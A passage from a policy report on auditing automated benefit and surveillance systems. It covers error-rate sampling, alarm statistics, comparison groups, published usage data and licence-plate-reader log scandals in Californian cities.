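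The SNAP sample of denials excludes households under active investigation for deliberate fraud, so it may miss households that were wrongly denied after a fraud flag led to an investigation. It also excludes households whose benefits stopped because their certification period expired, so it would miss many people who failed to return a renewal form.

Reviewers must also disregard a wrongful denial caused by a false answer from SAVE, the federal database for checking immigration status, if the state used the database properly. This is fair to the state's caseworkers, who could not have known the answer was false. But the household still went without benefits, and an agency that copied this rule would leave the errors caused by automated checks out of its error count.

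More importantly, SNAP's payment error rate does not count wrongful denials. Under a recent federal law, H.R. 1, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. A state can avoid the risk of an overpayment by denying a doubtful claim, and its error rate does not rise if the denial is wrong.

In unemployment insurance, the 0.50% underpayment rate likewise covers only claims that states paid. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study which estimated that improper denials might cost workers benefits worth over 3% of all regular state payments. If that estimate still held, the unpublished loss from denials would be at least six times the published underpayments.

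Both checks also stopped during the pandemic, when they might have been most useful. Congress let states suspend some of SNAP's quality control, and GAO's *Improper Payments* records that USDA could not estimate a rate for 2020 or 2021. The Labor Department reported no improper denial rates for 2021.

### How states made their results look better

In 2015 the USDA's Office of Inspector General reported on SNAP Quality Control in eight states. In all eight, private consultants or state "error review committees" had explained away errors that reviewers found, instead of reporting them. States had a financial reason to do this, because since 2004 USDA had paid them over $220 million in bonuses for good results and charged them almost $27 million in penalties for bad ones. Harden, the assistant inspector general for audit, told a Senate committee that nobody could place confidence in the reported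 error rate.

USDA's food agency objected that the auditors had read only 140 of about 12,000 cases, and that other improvements might explain why error rates had fallen. The first objection is not strong, because the sample was random. The second is stronger. The auditors attributed the fall mainly to the consultants because it generally followed their arrival, and timing alone cannot rule out other causes. Still, the case files showed that states treated errors differently from correct cases. In 2017 three state agencies settled accusations that they had falsified their quality control data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018).

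The reported rate was 3.2% in 2013 and 11.7% in 2023. More honest counting may explain some of the rise, but it is hard to say how much. FRAC notes that in 2022 USDA began to count certain paperwork faults as errors even when the household had received the right amount. USDA also ignores discrepancies below a threshold, which was $50 in 2012 and is now $58. An agency that changes its definition of an error should apply both the old and new definitions to the same files for a few months, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for a change in the system's performance.

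The error review committees also show how a second review can bias the error rate downward. If a second reviewer rereads only the files that the first reviewer marked as wrong, the second reviewer can remove errors from the count but never add any. The invented agency should have second reviewers reread a random selection of both the files marked wrong and the files marked correct, and its reviewers should not report to the director of claims.

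### The invented agency's monthly test

Each month the invented agency randomly selects 200 of its 20,000 denials. Reviewers receive the claim and its supporting records but not the original decision, and decide the claim from scratch under the current statute. They may call the claimant or an employer. They record separately whether the denial was wrong on the evidence the agency had and whether it was wrong only because of evidence that came later.

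At the normal wrongful denial rate of 5%, reviewers expect to find 10 errors. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

Most months will therefore have between 7 and 13 errors. The agency sets its alarm at 20, a little over three standard deviations above the normal figure.

| True wrongful denial rate | Errors expected in 200 files | Chance of 20 or more in one month |
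|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.27% |
| 8% | 16 | 18% |
| 12% | 24 | 84% |

If nothing is wrong, the alarm will sound about once every 31 years. If the error rate rises to 12%, it will probably sound in the first month. But if the rate rises only to 8%, it will take five or six months on average to sound, and the agency will wrongly deny an extra 600 claims in each of those months.

A smaller sample would make the test much weaker. SNAP's rules require a large state to review at least 800 denials and other negative actions a year, or 680 if it agrees not to dispute its error rate because of the sample size. At 800 a year, the state would review about 67 a month. An alarm level of 10 errors would give similarly few false alarms, but it would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 12% in the first month only 28% of the time. Samples of this size are adequate for estimating a yearly error rate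 but not for a monthly alarm.

The invented agency also needs its results within weeks, so it has to assign reviewers to this work full time. Existing programs allow more time. States have 115 days after the sampled month to submit their SNAP results, and the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* records their complaint that they may learn their standing too late. Unemployment investigators should finish 85% of sampled denials within 90 days.

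Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the count. Suppose they find all 10 wrong denials but also mark 2% of the 190 correct ones as wrong. They will report about 14 errors instead of 10, and the error rate will appear to be 6.9% instead of 5%. The same effect makes most fraud flags wrong. The agency can allow for these mistakes by giving reviewers some files whose answers it already knows.

### A running sum for smaller rises

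An alarm based on one month ignores earlier months. Seventeen errors followed by 18 and then 16 would be very unusual at a 5% error rate, but none of those months reaches 20. A running sum, which statisticians call a CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Each month the agency takes the number of errors, subtracts 13, and adds the result to the previous total. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. In symbols, where *x* is this month's errors,

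new sum = max(0, old sum + *x* − 13).

The number 13 is halfway between the 10 errors expected at a rate of 5% and the 16 expected at 8%, so the sum tends to fall back to zero in normal months and to climb by about three a month when the rate is 8%. The agency sets the alarm at a sum of 10. In this invented series, the wrongful denial rate rises to 8% at the start of the third month.

| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 13 | Running sum |
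|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 18 | +5 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | +3 | 11 |

The running sum raises the alarm in month 6, although no single month has reached 20. On average, it detects a rise to 8% in about four months, compared with five and a half for the single-month alarm. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 70 years.

The single-month alarm is better at detecting large rises. At 12%, it sounds in the first month 84% of the time, while a running sum that starts from zero would sound only about 62% of the time. The agency can use both on the same 200 files and still expect a false alarm at most about once every 21 years.

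### Small groups need samples of their own

Suppose a tenth of the hypothetical agency's denials go to disabled claimants. A random sample of 200 denials will contain about 20 of theirs, and on average one of those will be wrong if the group's error rate is 5%. To keep false alarms as rare as in the main test, the agency would have to set the alarm for this group at 5 errors. If the group's error rate rose to 12%, the alarm would have only about an 8% chance of sounding in the first month.

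The main alarm would not help much either. If 12% of denials were wrong for disabled claimants and 5% for everyone else, the overall error rate would be 5.7%, and the chance of finding 20 errors in a month would be about 1%.

The solution is to draw a separate sample of 200 from disabled claimants' denials, which restores the 84% chance. That chance depends almost entirely on the number of files reviewed rather than the size of the group. The second sample doubles the work, so an agency with many groups will have to choose the ones it has most reason to be concerned about, or combine several months of files and accept a later alarm.

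Analysts must weight the two samples by their share of denials before combining them. If reviewers find 16 errors among 200 disabled claimants and 8 among 200 others, the simple average error rate is 6%. But disabled claimants account for only a tenth of denials, so the agency's overall error rate is closer to (0.1 × 8%) + (0.9 × 4%) = 4.4%.

### Claims that the system never flags

A reviewer can usually re-decide a denial from the evidence, but detecting fraud normally requires an investigation. The invented agency's fraud flag marks 10,800 claims a month and leaves 89,200 unmarked, 100 of them fraudulent. If investigators open only the flagged claims, they will never find those 100, and the flag will seem to have missed nothing.

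The problem grows if the agency retrains the software on the results, because the new version will learn only from the kinds of people the old one flagged. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe a remedy that researchers proposed for predictive policing, where police find more crime in the places the software sends them. The software would learn from a new arrest only if the arrest was surprising given its earlier predictions.

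A random sample of unflagged claims also helps, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has found with its advances model. But when fraud is rare, the sample has to be large. If the invented agency investigated 200 unflagged claims a month, it would find no fraud in about four months out of five. Finding ten cases would take nearly 9,000 investigations, which would be expensive and trouble thousands of honest people.

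The agency can reduce the number by sampling more heavily among claims that scored just below the flag. Each sampled claim must then be weighted by the number of claims it represents. If investigators open one in 50 of the near misses and one in 1,000 of the rest, a fraud in the first group stands for 50 claims and a fraud in the second for 1,000. One fraud found among the low scores can therefore change the estimate a lot, so the agency should publish the margin of error with the estimate.

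### Deciding some cases without the system

Rechecking decisions gives the error rate, but it does not show whether officials would have done better without the software. A baseline from before launch helps at first but becomes less useful as claimants and the law change. Engstrom and Ho propose a method they call prospective benchmarking. Whenever an agency adopts an AI tool, it would set aside a random selection of cases for officials to decide without it, as a comparison group.

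At the Social Security Administration, for example, staff would switch off Insight, a tool that checks disability decisions for quality problems, in randomly chosen cases. Investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission would examine some cases without seeing risk scores. Because the cases are chosen at random, a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from the tool. Engstrom and Ho contrast this with the Social Security Administration's comparison between offices that had volunteered to group similar cases and offices that had refused. The offices that volunteered may have had keener managers, which could also explain a difference in results.

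The invented agency could reserve 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims for officials to decide. At the usual denial rate, they would deny about 200, and reviewers could re-decide all of those along with 200 of the software's denials. Suppose 8% of the officials' denials are wrong, compared with 5% of the software's. Reviewers would find about 16 errors against 10 in one month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year the totals would be about 192 and 120, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The agency should also recheck some approved claims from both groups, because software that approved nearly everyone would make very few wrongful denials.

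The ethical objection to a lottery is that it gives some claimants a worse process, which in this example would cause about six extra wrongful denials a month. But the agency does not know in advance which process is worse, and if the software had been worse, the lottery would have spared people harm. Reviewers will re-decide all 200 denials anyway, so the agency can prevent most of the harm by having them do it before the letters go out, though some claimants will wait a little longer.

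Engstrom and Ho expect some to argue that if a tool works, the agency should use it everywhere. They reply that the agency still needs to learn whether it works. This reply becomes weaker after several years of good results, when the agency could reasonably shrink the comparison group. It should probably still keep a small one, because the agency can also use it to detect later changes and to keep officials in practice at deciding cases themselves.

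A legal objection is that the state should treat like cases alike. Claimants in both groups have the same entitlements and the same right to appeal, but a statute that prescribes a single procedure might still need amending. US law may even favour such comparisons, because courts judge whether a procedure is fair partly by its risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agencies need clear benchmarks to know whether people or software pose the greater risk, and that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. Courts have not settled the matter, and Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that people often struggle to get a court to hear a challenge to an agency's software.

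Officials who have worked with the software may also have learned to look only for the problems it flags, which would make it seem more accurate in the comparison than it is. Engstrom and Ho suggest including staff who had long experience before the launch, though there will be fewer of them each year. Officials who fear for their jobs may take unusual care with the reserved cases, while those who like the software may take less care. Working in teams would make deliberate carelessness harder.

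People and software can agree and both be wrong. In Michigan, examiners followed the same written rules as MiDAS, so a comparison group would probably have understated the fault. Reviewers still need to check the reserved cases against the law.

### Changes in the inputs and in language models

Re-deciding claims is slow, whereas a computer can check the incoming data every day. A test for input drift compares today's claims with those the agency used to test the system. One common measure, the population stability index, divides claims into categories and adds up

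(share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before).

Suppose people with irregular wages rise from a tenth to a third of denials, as in the earlier example of the employer that moved to casual contracts. The index is then 0.35. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.25 indicates a large change, so the agency would have reason to review more of these claims before the monthly sample came back.

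Such tests need a threshold based on the size of the change, because with 20,000 denials almost any change is statistically significant. A rise from 10% to 11% would be nearly five standard deviations but have little effect on the overall error rate. The agency also has to choose the right inputs. At HMRC, a chart of the dates of absence would have revealed the switch to five years of records, which did not show in the overall match rate. The fault in Australia's automatic cancellations arose when the law changed, and no drift test would have found it.

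Language models need another kind of check, because a supplier can replace the model while the inputs stay the same. The hypothetical agency keeps 300 medical letters, some real with the names removed and some written for the test. For each letter, two experienced caseworkers have listed the facts that a summary must include. After every update, and once a month in case the supplier changed something without notice, the agency has the model summarize each letter ten times and counts how often the summaries omit a listed fact.

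The ten runs of one letter are not independent, so an analyst should compare the versions letter by letter. Suppose that after an update, 12 letters have more omissions than before, 3 have fewer, and the other 285 are unchanged. If the update made no overall difference, 12 or more of those 15 letters would get worse only about 2% of the time. Staff should read the 12 letters before accepting the update, because a missing date and a missing diagnosis are very different faults.

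The supplier should not see the letters, or it may tune the model to them. The agency needs to add recent letters from time to time and keep most of the old ones for comparison. Even a perfect score would apply only to those 300 letters, so reviewers should keep comparing live summaries with the originals.

### False alarms from repeated testing

The more tests an agency runs, the more false alarms it will get. If the invented agency applied its single-month rule to 20 groups, it would run 240 tests a year. Each test would have a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one during the year would be about 47%. With the 5% significance level that many researchers use, the agency should expect 12 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

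Raising each test's alarm level divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the tests, but it also makes real faults harder to detect. It may be better to keep the levels fairly low and immediately draw another few hundred files after a first alarm. A real fault will appear again in the new sample, while a chance result usually will not.

Repeatedly testing a growing total causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst adds each month's results to all the earlier ones and tests the total at the 5% level. After twelve monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in five, and if the analyst continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

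Sequential tests avoid this because they allow for repeated looks from the start. The invented agency could begin with a score of 1 and update it after every file. If the denial was wrong, it multiplies the score by 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6. If the denial was right, it multiplies by 0.92 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.97. These are the ratios between how likely each result is at an error rate of 8% and at 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is exactly

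(0.05 × 1.6) + (0.95 × 0.92 ÷ 0.95) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the analyst looks. A month with 10 errors in 200 files multiplies the score by about a quarter, and a month with 16 multiplies it by about five. Three months with 16 errors each would take it from 1 to about 127 and raise the alarm.

This test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new version is worse than the old one. It works less well for a system that has run well for years, because the score will have shrunk almost to nothing and will take a long time to recover. The running sum avoids this problem because it never falls below zero. It is nearly the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, but because it keeps restarting, it will eventually give a false alarm.

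### Australia's technical standard

Official instructions tend to leave these choices to the agency. Australia's government standard for AI is fairly detailed about what to monitor. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* contains twelve mandatory criteria. Agencies must test systems periodically after deployment, monitor performance and drift against "pre-defined metrics", track error rates, and assess whether human oversight is effective. The standard suggests that interviewing users face to face and watching them work may reveal more about oversight than a survey.

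The standard also tells agencies to look for missing data, for example by checking whether some groups are not using the system. The tests described so far all miss this problem, because a claimant who gives up on an online form never receives a denial that reviewers could sample.

The standard does not set a testing interval, a sample size or an alarm level. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a benefits system and a system that sorts post need different tests. But an agency could comply with the wording by testing one small sample a year. The requirement to define metrics in advance is still valuable, because officials who set the error limit after finding 21 errors will be tempted to choose a higher number, such as 25.

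Under the Australian standard's one-line criterion on compliance, agencies are to monitor the "compliance of the AI system", but the criterion doesn't specify what the system must comply with. An agency could therefore test its software only against outdated business rules, as the department did with the Targeted Compliance Framework. An agency that adopts the standard should specify the statute its reviewers will use, the number of files they will read each month and the number of errors that will raise an alarm.

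## Publishing usage data

The monthly test gives the invented agency an estimate of how many of its denials are wrong. Claimants, journalists and legislators can use that estimate only if the agency publishes it in enough detail for them to notice problems that officials have missed or prefer not to disclose.

### Existence, use and outcomes

An agency can disclose that a system exists, how often and on whom staff use it, and how its decisions turn out. Inventories mostly cover only the first of these. Usage figures would show that the invented agency's fraud software flags 10,800 claims a month, but readers would need outcome figures to learn that 9,900 of those claims are honest.

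Police in Redwood City, California, have 25 cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars. In one 30-day period in 2026, the cameras detected over 760,000 vehicles and police searched the data almost 380 times, according to The Almanac (2026). These figures show how many cameras police have and how much they use them. To judge the results, a resident would also need to know how many searches helped to solve a crime and how many led officers to stop the wrong driver.

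Outcome figures are especially useful to people who cannot tell whether a system treated them fairly. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people find it difficult to assess whether an opaque system discriminated against them. A claimant could at least use a table of wrongful denial rates by group to judge whether to be suspicious.

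### A quarterly release for the invented agency

The agency could publish these fields six weeks after each quarter ends, on a web page and as a machine-readable file.

| Field | Fixed definition | Figure for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| System | Permanent identifier, and every version in use during the quarter | Two systems, one version of each |
| Claims decided | Claims with a final decision dated in the quarter | 300,000 |
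| Denials | Decided claims that received no award | 60,000 (20%) |
| Main reason for denial | One reason per denial, from a published list | Income too high 27,000; document missing 24,000; other 9,000 |
| Fraud flags | Claims that the software flagged at least once | 32,400 |
| Overrides | Flags that an investigator cleared | 16,200 (50%) |
| Wrongful denials | Denials in a random sample that reviewers would have granted under the current statute | 30 of 600 (5%, plus or minus 1.7 points) |
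| Appeals | Appeals against denials made two quarters earlier | 4,800 (8%) |
| Reversals | Those appeals that succeeded, including settlements | 1,920 (40%) |
| Results by group | The same rates for each group that has its own sample | A separate table |

With the margin of error, readers can work out that the agency wrongly denied between 2,000 and 4,000 claims, and they will not assume that a rise from 5% to 5.5% is real. The reasons for denial matter because totals can hide a fault, as Medicaid's monthly figures did. If denials for "document missing" doubled in one quarter, outsiders could ask whether the agency had lost the documents. When a monthly alarm sounds and a second sample confirms the problem, the agency should announce it at once instead of waiting for the next release.

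Definitions have to stay fixed. If the agency began to class claims with a missing document as "withdrawn", reported denials would fall from 60,000 to 36,000 even though no more families received a payment. A public log would give the date and reason for any change in definition, and the agency would publish the old and new series side by side for a year. The log should also list software updates and corrections to earlier figures.

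Even an improvement in how searches are recorded can make usage data hard to compare over time. Flock Safety, the largest US supplier of licence-plate readers, used to let officers type any reason for a search. In December 2025 it began requiring them to choose an offence from a standard list as well, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), an inquiry by a panel of county residents. A chart of the reasons for searches would show a sudden change that month, even if officers' purposes had stayed the same.

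### Hiding small counts

Readers can sometimes identify a person from a small count, so agencies often hide counts below a threshold such as 10.

| Denials | Office A | Office B | Both offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled claimants | 4 | 31 | 35 |
| Other claimants | 42 | 123 | 165 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

If the agency hid only the 4, a reader could still work it out by subtracting 42 from 46, or 31 from 35. The agency would have to hide all four figures for the separate groups and offices. A better option would be to publish only the combined column, which still shows how many disabled claimants the agency denied.

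The threshold of 10 should not apply to counts from random samples. Suppose reviewers find 3 wrong denials among 60 disabled claimants in a national sample. Publishing that count would not identify anyone, because outsiders do not know whose files the reviewers drew, and withholding it would hide the agency's only evidence about the group. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so the agency should publish that range with the count.

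### Police logs as a test

Licence-plate readers are the best-documented test of usage logs. They show who reads the logs, how quickly, and what happens afterwards. But plate readers supply leads to police officers and do not decide benefits, so their logs cannot be used to predict a benefits agency's error rate.

Each camera records the plate, time and place of every passing vehicle. Officers can search their own city's data and any data that other agencies share with them, and the system logs each search. Since 2016 California has prohibited its police from sharing the data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The table draws on Maxwell's *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (2026), KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*, The Almanac, the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury and *NorCal ALPR Audit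 Pt. 1*, which the advocacy group Secure Justice published in November 2026.

| Searches | Who examined the logs | How long the problem ran | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million by outside agencies in San Francisco's data | Journalists | August 2024 to February 2025 | Flock removed nationwide sharing for California agencies by March 2025 |
| 299 on behalf of outside agencies in San Francisco's data | Police, in a routine audit in May 2026 | About a year, possibly longer | Police cut off the centre whose access the searchers used |
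| At least 99 in Redwood City's data | Police, after a newspaper's questions | About two years | The city sought new bids and declined to renew its Flock contract automatically |
| Up to 34.6% of outside searches at nine Northern California agencies | Secure Justice, mostly through records requests | Unclear, as the logs covered between one month and about 55 | Flock had already removed nationwide sharing |

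### San Francisco

San Francisco's police chief, Derrick Lew, disclosed the 299 searches at a Police Commission meeting on 17 June 2026. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center had permission to search the city's data. According to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026), analysts from another network used the centre's access at night on behalf of about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. Lew said that none of the searches mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights.

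Police put the improper searches at 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches in a year. The percentage is a poor measure here because the improper searches all came through one route that should have been closed, unlike wrongful denials, which are scattered among ordinary decisions. How long the route stayed open is more informative, but the police could not tell because they had checked the logs only from 1 May 2025. The check therefore also missed the 1.6 million earlier searches, which had ended in February.

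A routine audit found the problem, so Flock's spokesperson was being partly fair in telling KTVU that the audit logs had enabled the police to find it and that "This is how accountability is designed to work." But each search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, whose logs should have held the same evidence. Lew said only San Francisco discovered the problem, so keeping logs evidently does little good unless someone reads them.

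The logs also recorded searches but not their results. Lew said the police did not know which searches had produced a match, and so did not know what information had gone out, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

In September the city's Human Rights Commission reported on the earlier, much larger episode. It found that the police had not violated San Francisco's sanctuary laws, which limit help with immigration enforcement, and had not known that Flock had switched on nationwide searching. It urged five fixes (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD*). The sanctuary finding does not settle whether the sharing was lawful, because state law forbids sharing with outside agencies for any reason. EFF, a digital rights group, had argued in 2025 that the 1.6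 million searches violated that law.

Mayor Daniel Lurie announced tighter rules on 29 September. Officers must link each search to an incident number and state a reason, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026). The department will review its search logs monthly, and the city's Department of Police Accountability will audit them every year. Police will remove data from Flock's platform after 30 days but keep it themselves for 12 months, and officers will need their leaders' approval to see the older data. Maxwell reports that the rules address three of the commission's five recommendations. The department did not gain direct control over nationwide searching, and it chose to leave some available transparency settings off.

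Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) wrote in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* that the policy would do nothing to stop actual harms. In *San Francisco Tightens Flock Camera Rules, but Privacy Advocate Calls Changes ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026), a privacy advocate called the changes "performative", and the article noted that similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches. Solinsky Duryea (2026) found in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that San Francisco still kept its photographs longer than other Bay Area cities. The police said a 2023 city ordinance left them no choice, though the city's supervisors could amend it.

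The criticism is strongest against the incident-number rule. The San Francisco Police Department's earlier notice, *ALPR Data Searches*, already told officers to enter an incident number or a reason, and barred them from searching on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies. Analysts outside the department ran the 299 searches, so a rule for the city's own officers would probably not have stopped them. The monthly review is more promising, because reviewers could find a similar problem within weeks instead of a year if they read outside agencies' searches as well as their own officers'.

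### Redwood City

The newspaper Redwood City Pulse (2026) requested the search records of Redwood City's police department, and on 6 May asked the chief, Kristina Bell, about several searches that looked improper. Bell defended each one and said the next day that the city had seen no evidence of unauthorised access. She later ordered a review of 10,192,450 log entries going back to April 2023, and staff built their own tool to analyse them. On 12 August she told a public meeting that staff had identified 99 unauthorised searches.

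Bell said the department had previously checked its own settings instead of Flock's, which was the "wrong approach". Ninety-six of the searches occurred because Flock had wrongly categorised some agencies as Californian. Flock employees had run the other three as demonstrations, without the department's permission. Australia's employment department had made much the same mistake with its business rules. Officials in both departments were more reassured by their checks than they should have been.

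The true number may be higher than 99. The regional intelligence centre that let outside analysts search San Francisco's data also had access to Redwood City's, and searched it almost 800,000 times in two weeks of January 2025. Such searches appear in the log under the name of a California agency. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury calls this "side-sharing" and warns that it is hard to detect, because the logs record who ran a search but not who finally received the result. The city also could not establish whether the 99 searches had returned any images. Flock thought it highly unlikely, and Bell acknowledged that she was relying on "the vendor's assessment of its own system."

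Nearby Mountain View reacted much more strongly. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that a police audit found federal agencies had accessed data from one camera in 2024. Berkeley's police accountability board (Berkeley PAB, 2026) reports that a statewide search setting had also been on for 29 of the 30 cameras, allowing about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut down every camera on 2 February 2026, and three weeks later the council voted to end the contract.

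### Ten agencies in Northern California

Secure Justice obtained logs from ten agencies and found searches by federal or out-of-state agencies at nine. In Rohnert Park, these made up 665,365 of 1,924,949 outside searches, or 34.6%. The share was 29.9% in Auburn, 17.7% in Lakeport, 16.7% in Elk Grove and 0.0013% in Grass Valley. Napa, the tenth agency, had used Flock since 2022 but provided only one month of logs, from April 2026. Those logs showed no such searches, but Flock had already removed nationwide sharing by then, so they can't show whether federal or out-of-state agencies searched Napa's data before the change.

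The group is not neutral. Its director, Brian Hofer, said in June that it would take San Francisco to court again. But it handled the figures carefully. One network-wide search leaves an entry in the log of every agency whose data it touches, so the group compared percentages instead of adding up totals. Adding up the entries for San Francisco's 299 searches could give a total of more than 158,000. Most of the 991,211 searches that Houston's police made of Auburn's data were probably also part of much wider searches, so the figure does not show that Houston took a special interest in the small Californian city.

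### Uses that required reports left out

A law that requires reports does not guarantee complete ones. San Diego's police must report each year on their surveillance technology. The San Diego Police Department (2025) said an internal audit had found that one report, already submitted, left out a period from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024, when a Flock error let other California agencies search the department's license plate reader data. The department resubmitted the report, but the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) urged the council to stop using the readers until the police had corrected the amended version too.

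Police can also decide that a new tool falls outside the reporting rule. San Diego's department bought Flock Nova, which analyses data from surveillance systems the city had already approved. The police concluded that the contract did not need to go to the privacy board, so the board never heard about it, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The reasoning is weak because combining approved sources can reveal things about a person that no single source does.

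The gap was wider in New Orleans, where The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network and had left them out of the facial recognition reports they were required to give the city council. A count of the searches officers requested will miss alerts that arrive without a request. The invented agency's release should list every outside source of scores, flags or alerts, including free ones, and an official should sign a statement that there are no others. Auditors can compare the list with contracts and the sources caseworkers cite in individual files.

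### Objections to publishing

Fraud investigators worry that published data will help people cheat. The risk depends on how detailed the data is. Knowing that the software raised 32,400 flags would not help a fraudster avoid one. But if the release showed that the software flags nearly everyone who changed bank accounts in the past 30 days, a fraudster would wait until day 31. The agency can publish totals promptly but give the breakdown by cause only to an auditor until it has changed the rule. Delay does not remove every risk. If the flag caught only a fifth of fraud, publishing that figure might tempt some people to commit fraud, but legislators would need to know that they were paying for such a weak tool.

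Police argue similarly for secrecy during an investigation, but they can withhold plate numbers and case details while publishing how many searches each agency ran. A fixed delay also protects ongoing cases. If San Francisco had published its search log with a six-month delay, the earliest improper searches its audit covered could have become public around November 2025, half a year before the police noticed them. Some departments already publish information that others might consider unsafe to release. San Diego, for example, puts the locations of all 500 of its cameras online.

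Privacy is a better reason for withholding individual records, even with the names removed. But researchers can't answer every question from tables, such as whether the software treats disabled people with irregular wages worse than it treats other disabled people or other people with irregular wages. The agency can let approved researchers work on linked records inside a secure system, with names removed, and check their results for small counts before releasing them. The agency should not choose the researchers itself, because it may turn away its critics. Research also takes a long time, so this access can't replace the quarterly release.

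Suppliers sometimes claim that usage data is a trade secret. The claim is hard to defend for a count of how often officials used a product, and Flock, which supplies license plate readers, itself runs a public portal where police departments can post such figures. But the departments control what appears there, and the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury found that Daly City had not enabled its portal and that Foster City had left out the report on data sharing. Contracts often do little to help. Only one of the 14 Flock contracts the jurors reviewed expressly required the company to follow California's rules on license plate data.

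Staff time is a constraint. The log of outside searches for one department can reach 25,000 entries a month, and the jurors had to load the files into a database to analyse them. Four of the county's 17 agencies gave the jurors no audit reports. But limited staff time does not explain why agencies don't publish audits they have already finished. The jurors rated seven agencies' audits as strong, including Redwood City's, but only two of the seven had published them. For the invented agency, most of the staff time goes to rechecking 200 denials a month, which it does anyway.

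Officials also fear that outsiders will misread the figures, which sometimes happens. Redwood City Pulse found two searches in Redwood City's log by another California police force with the reason "immigration fraud". They looked like illegal help with immigration enforcement, but Bell said that the suspect had allegedly posed as an immigration lawyer to cheat clients. The word "warrant" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a judge's warrant or an administrative one from a federal immigration agency. Often the stated reason is too vague to interpret at all. The jurors found that 13.1% of the 2025 searches of one department's data gave only "Investigation" as the reason.

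Better records and a short explanation beside each figure would prevent many of these mistakes. Keeping the data secret would not prevent them, because journalists can obtain the raw log through a records request, as the newspaper did, and will then read it without the explanations. Officials can also misread their own data. Bell said in May that there was no evidence of unauthorised access, but her department's log already contained that evidence.

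## Holding regular public hearings

Readers of the invented agency's quarterly release can see that wrongful denials have risen, but they cannot make the director of claims explain why. A standing hearing gives the public a way to do that. It is a public hearing, required by rule at regular intervals, where an agency must present its usage data and answer for it.

### Fixing the date in advance

Legislators can also question an agency before it buys a system, or after the system has caused a scandal. Before a purchase, officials can only describe what they expect to happen. In March 2026 the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, considered a plan to photograph illegal dumping from the air. It advised that the supplier keep unredacted images for no more than a week and certify that it had deleted them, according to the minutes in the commission's April *Meeting Agenda* (2026).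 These conditions were sensible, but nobody could know yet whether the supplier would meet them.

After a scandal there is plenty of evidence, but people have already been harmed. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt reported more than three years after the government stopped raising debts from averaged income. Officials who expect to be sued also have good reason to say as little as possible.

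Quarterly hearings with fixed dates take place even when nothing has gone wrong. Officials answer the same questions each time, so the panel learns what a normal answer looks like and can follow up in May on a promise made in February. Philadelphia held its first hearing on AI in October 2025. A first hearing can establish which systems a city uses, but the panel has no earlier answers for comparison and needs a second hearing to check whether officials kept their promises. In the US federal government, memorandum M-25-21 mentions public hearings only as an optional way to collect feedback.

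### Oakland's yearly reviews

Oakland reviews every surveillance technology that its departments use. Many of these tools make no decisions about anyone, so the city is more useful as a model of procedure than as a test of AI oversight. Its Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor. The process has five steps:

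1. The commission reviews a proposed policy for using the technology, and the city council approves it.
2. Each year the department writes a report under eleven headings. They cover how staff used the technology, who received the data, what it was installed on, where, complaints and the race of the people affected, audits and violations, data breaches, effectiveness, public records requests, costs, and any change the department wants in the policy.
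3. The commission discusses the report at a public meeting, which residents can attend in person or online.
4. It makes one of three recommendations. It can find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe, that the city should stop using the technology, or that the policy needs changes.
5. The council decides.

On 4 June 2026 the commission considered six annual reports. The table follows the draft minutes published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission.

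| Report for 2025 | Recorded discussion | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate readers | Search procedures, the policy, and whether wider data sharing works | Favourable, with a request for evidence next year |
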